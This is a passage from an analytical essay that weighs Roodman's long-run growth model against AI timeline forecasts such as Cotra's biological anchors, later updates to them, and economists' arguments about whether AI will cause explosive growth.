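The table compares the results for B = 0.55 and g₁ = 30% with Davidson's.

| Growth in 2020 | Davidson's median year for 30% growth | Simplified time to 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's model) | 2043 | 20 years |
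| 3.5% | about 2075 | 46 years |
| 2% | about 2110 | 85 years |

An economy that starts at 2% growth spends about 65 of the climb's 85 years reaching 7%, the rate at which Roodman's model already places the world. Starting at 7% would therefore leave about 20 years.

Davidson described his adjustments as "hacky". For the 2% case, he multiplied the model's growth rate by two-sevenths at every step, which gave a date of 2110. Another method gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale. The 3.5% case is the more direct comparison because it uses GWP growth itself. The 2% case suits a forecaster who expects poorer countries' catch-up growth to end.

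He did not claim that the adjustments improve the model, and warned that they may overcorrect if growth has been unusually slow recently. Roodman's starting point is better if one process has governed all of history and slow growth in recent decades was bad luck, because growth should then return towards the higher rate. If the process has changed, the recent rate is the better guide. Davidson gave the adjusted versions more weight as an outside view. They still assume that growth will accelerate as it did over the long run, so a forecaster who doubts that pattern has reason to think even 2075 is too early.

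### Growth since 2019

Roodman's data stop in 2019, so the years since provide a small test of his model. The table compares actual world growth with the same simplified calculation, which starts from 7% in 2020. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. Those for 2025 and 2026 are the fund's October figures, reported in Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

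| Year | Actual world growth | Simplified curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | 7.0% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| 2026 | 3.1% (forecast) | 9.1% |

On these figures, world output in 2026 will be about 23% above its 2019 level, an average increase of 3% a year. If output had followed the curve, it would have risen by about 70%. The pandemic accounts for the fall in 2020 and much of the rebound in 2021, and Al-Monitor links this year's slowdown to energy prices driven up by war. But from 2022 to 2025, growth never exceeded half the rate on the curve. In April, the IMF projected that growth would still be 3.1% in 2031.

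Slow growth delays the explosion that the equation predicts but doesn't prevent it. By the end of 2025, output was about 19% above its 2019 level, which raises the predicted growth rate from 7% to about 7.7%. In the simplified version, the time left until infinity falls from 26 years to just under 24, a drop of less than two and a half years over a six-year period.

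## How much weight the trend deserves beside forecasts of AI itself

Since 2020, world growth has fallen short of Roodman's curve, while AI has advanced faster than the best-known forecast of it allowed. Ajeya Cotra, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, released that forecast in 2020, a few months after his paper. Her method, biological anchors, estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities taken from biology. A forecaster who used Roodman's curve as a substitute for evidence about AI would have had to explain both the shortfall in growth and the faster progress in AI.

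### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) sets out her four-step calculation.

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Allow for better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years.
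3. Allow for cheaper hardware. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
4. Project what developers will spend. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

In the first and hardest step, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses at how much computation "trained" it.

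| Anchor | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor counts the operations of one brain from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming about 10^21 animals at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor gives the model as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

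The three neural-network anchors assume a model that computes about as much as a brain for each second of experience. They differ in the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years. Cotra considered the effective horizon the largest uncertainty in her forecast. She kept the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

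She estimated an 8% chance that the training becomes affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her alternative assumptions gave medians from 2040 to 2090.

These dates are estimates of when somebody could pay for the training. Developers would still have to build the system, and businesses would have to adopt it, before world output responded. Roodman's model estimates when output itself would rise. The two medians, 2050 and 2047, refer to different events, so their closeness does not mean that they independently confirm each other.

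### How the inputs fared

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median earlier, to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, since newer data suggested about one year.

The assumption about algorithmic progress turned out to be the main error. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using data from Epoch AI. He found that effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one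 study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, and had assumed slower progress for a broader task. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

In a simplified calculation, the assumed growth rate moves the forecast by 18 years. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.32 for algorithms). GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. Closing that gap takes 29 years at 2.5-fold a year, until 2049, and 11 years at 10.7-fold, until 2031. The medium horizon is a fair choice here because, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten, using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's estimate.

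Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, did a fuller version of this exercise using Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's method, which accounts for AI's help in its own development. In the original model, AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Updating only Epoch AI's growth figures moves that date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. The average date across his scenarios is about 2030. The 2.5% figure accounts for about half of the shift from 2040 to 2028, and Crox admits that this judgement is hard to ground in data.

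Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the computation a brain uses is a poor guide to what a machine built on other principles would need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that a forecast of steady algorithmic progress would miss, so he thought AI would probably arrive well before 2050. Alexander found no such break by early 2026. Progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, but the earlier dates Yudkowsky favoured looked better than hers.

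This record gives no reason to trust any single date from the method. The method's advantage is that Alexander and Crox could find the input that was wrong, replace it and see how the result changed. Roodman's equation can't be corrected this way because it has no input for AI.

### From fast growth to a date for AI

Some readers nevertheless derived a date for AI from the growth record. They reasoned that the long-run trend suggests growth of 30% a year within decades, that only transformative AI could plausibly cause such growth, and that transformative AI must therefore be coming within decades too.

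If the second premise is true, explosive growth by a given date cannot be more probable than transformative AI by that date. A forecaster whose probabilities break this rule can fix them by raising the probability of transformative AI or lowering the probability of explosive growth. The right choice depends on whether the trend or the direct evidence about AI is more reliable, which the premise does not establish.

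Davidson, who had studied Roodman's model for his own growth report, thought the inference unreliable. Anyone who had reasoned this way in recent decades would have been wrong, because the equation's predicted date for 30% growth kept moving later. Its dates are still too early because it starts from an inflated growth rate of 7%. Davidson's main objection concerns population.

Kremer's loop, in which output supports more people and they produce more ideas, no longer operates. Since about 1880, fertility in the leading economies has fallen even as income per person has risen. Many economists explain growth with a rule that can be written in simplified form as

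g = c·R / A^d

where A is the level of technology, g its annual growth rate, R the number of researchers, c a constant and d a positive number that measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If R stays fixed, g falls as technology advances. If R grows at a steady rate n, g settles at n/d, so with d = 3, growth of 3% a year in the number of researchers sustains growth of 1% in technology. If better technology feeds a larger population, R rises along with A, and growth accelerates whenever R rises faster than A^d.

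One rule can thus explain both the acceleration before about 1900 and the steady growth afterwards. It also predicts a slowdown once population stops growing. Davidson therefore trusts models of this kind more than Roodman's for the coming decades, unless something restores the feedback loop.

AI could restart the feedback loop between output and ideas. More output would pay for more computers, which would run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. But Roodman's equation treats the loop as if it had never stopped. It can estimate how strongly growth responds to output while the loop operates, but it cannot predict when AI will restart the loop. The new loop might also be stronger or weaker than the old one, since developers can copy an AI system immediately, but people may be unwilling to hand over some of their work.

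One reader objected that the world has about four times as many people as in 1880 but its economy isn't growing four times as fast, and asked why many AI workers would do better. Davidson answered that when ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep growth steady. Growth accelerates only if more output leads to more researchers, which has not happened since the demographic transition but would happen with AI.

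Davidson grants that Roodman's fuller model can explode even with a constant population, but only if its other parameters take more extreme values, which are hard to reconcile with a century in which growth did not accelerate. He concludes that the model is useful evidence that growth could rise dramatically, but is otherwise not very informative about when AI will come.

### What a small weight does

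The record can still affect a forecast by changing what counts as a surprising claim. In a 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky responded to the objection that a transformation this century is too strange to believe without extraordinary evidence. A great acceleration looks like an anomaly to someone who considers only the steady growth of the past two centuries, but that steady growth is itself an anomaly over ten thousand years. He has also calculated that if the economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The present pattern must therefore end at some point, though the end could be a gradual slowdown many centuries from now.

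In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy, a sceptic, agreed that past accelerations are a good reason to give another one some chance. But he added that people do not usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that several transformative technologies have arrived since the industrial revolution without explosive growth.

Karnofsky and his critics can each claim to be taking the outside view. In "Taboo 'Outside View'" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that people had stretched the term from forecasting with a reference class to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. The evidence that outside views improve forecasts mainly concerns the original technique, so it gives little support to the others. He advised forecasters to drop the term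 and name the method they are using. In those terms, Roodman's projection is a trend extrapolation and the suspicion of radical change is a rule of thumb, and each needs its own defence.

Roodman argues for giving his curve some weight because of how it affects the odds of extreme outcomes. In the discussion of Garfinkel's critique, he wrote that adding even a tiny share of the curve to a conventional forecast fattens the forecast's tails and makes expected future output infinite.

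Suppose a forecaster gives Roodman's curve 5% weight and treats explosive growth by 2100 as certain if the curve is right. The other 95% goes to a conventional forecast that puts the chance at 10%. The combined probability is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%, or 14.5%, an increase of 4.5 points. At 5% weight, the curve can't add more than five points to any conventional forecast.

The median hardly changes. The new median is the 52.6th percentile of the conventional forecast (0.5/0.95 = 0.526). If that forecast centres on average growth of 2.5% a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, median output in 2100 rises from about 6.2 times today's level to about 6.5 times.

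Giving Roodman's model any positive weight, whether 5% or 0.001%, makes expected output infinite, so expected output cannot help anyone choose a weight. The result also depends on an infinity that Roodman himself does not believe in. If the explosion instead stopped at 1,000 times today's output, and the conventional forecast were a sixfold rise, a 5% weight would make expected output about 56 times today's. With a ceiling of a million times today's output, it would be about 50,000 times. The answer depends on the ceiling, and the growth record does not show where that ceiling is.

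An extra 4.5 percentage points of probability can matter a great deal to a funder deciding whether to prepare for upheaval, but they barely change an estimate of when AI will arrive.

### Starting beliefs and mechanisms in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far arguments can move such probabilities. In 2022 it brought together 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), one question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5% and the median expert at 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people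 with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

Roodman's curve makes growth above 15% before 2100 almost certain, so these answers limit how much weight the forecasters could consistently give it. A superforecaster who gave such growth a 2.5% chance could put at most about 2.5% weight on the curve. An expert who gave it a 25% chance could put at most 25% weight on the curve, and that much only if they had no other reason to expect such growth.

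The essay in Asterisk attributes the deadlock to starting beliefs that people form over a lifetime from evidence mostly unrelated to AI, and that the arguments on both sides are too weak to shift. This explanation fits the growth record well, because the record's effect on a forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster already regards the past two centuries or the past ten thousand years as normal.

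Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI capabilities, but it does not show that they were wrong about economic growth, because world growth has stayed near 3% while AI has advanced.

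Economists have tried to explain how both could continue. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point to "weak links", tasks that hold back production because AI cannot yet do them. In the strictest case, where every product needs fixed amounts of every task, perfectly automating half the work only doubles output, as people move to the other half. Automating 90% raises it tenfold. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that they project output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. With other assumptions, the same model produces explosive growth much sooner.

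Coey doubts that these results will persuade AI optimists. Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as raising productivity across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. They do not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so their model cannot represent AI improving itself. They also fit the model to more than 40 years of data, most of which predate the recent advances. Coey's suggestions are sensible, but he has not built a model to show how much they would change the result. Potlogea and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI did build an alternative model, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, that links investment in AI to automation. They found that it produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

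The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that a textbook model can generate an explosion once machines replace labour, much as Roodman's does when output feeds every input. But in practice, they argue, several things would all have to happen:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy;
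- people keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not mainly on personal services or scarce physical goods;
- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain;
- automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

They consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. To make such rates easier to judge, they calculate how much an economy would grow over 15 years. At 4.7% a year it would double, while at 16.6% it would become ten times as large. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

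Roodman's curve conflicts with Moll and Imas's view over the period they discuss, although it describes the whole world, not just advanced economies. Starting from 7% growth in 2020, the simplified version without shocks passes 10% in 2028, but starting from the 3.5% that the world economy had been averaging, it does not pass 10% until about 2054. The long-run trend therefore contradicts Moll and Imas only for a forecaster who also accepts the equation's estimate of how fast the world should already be growing.
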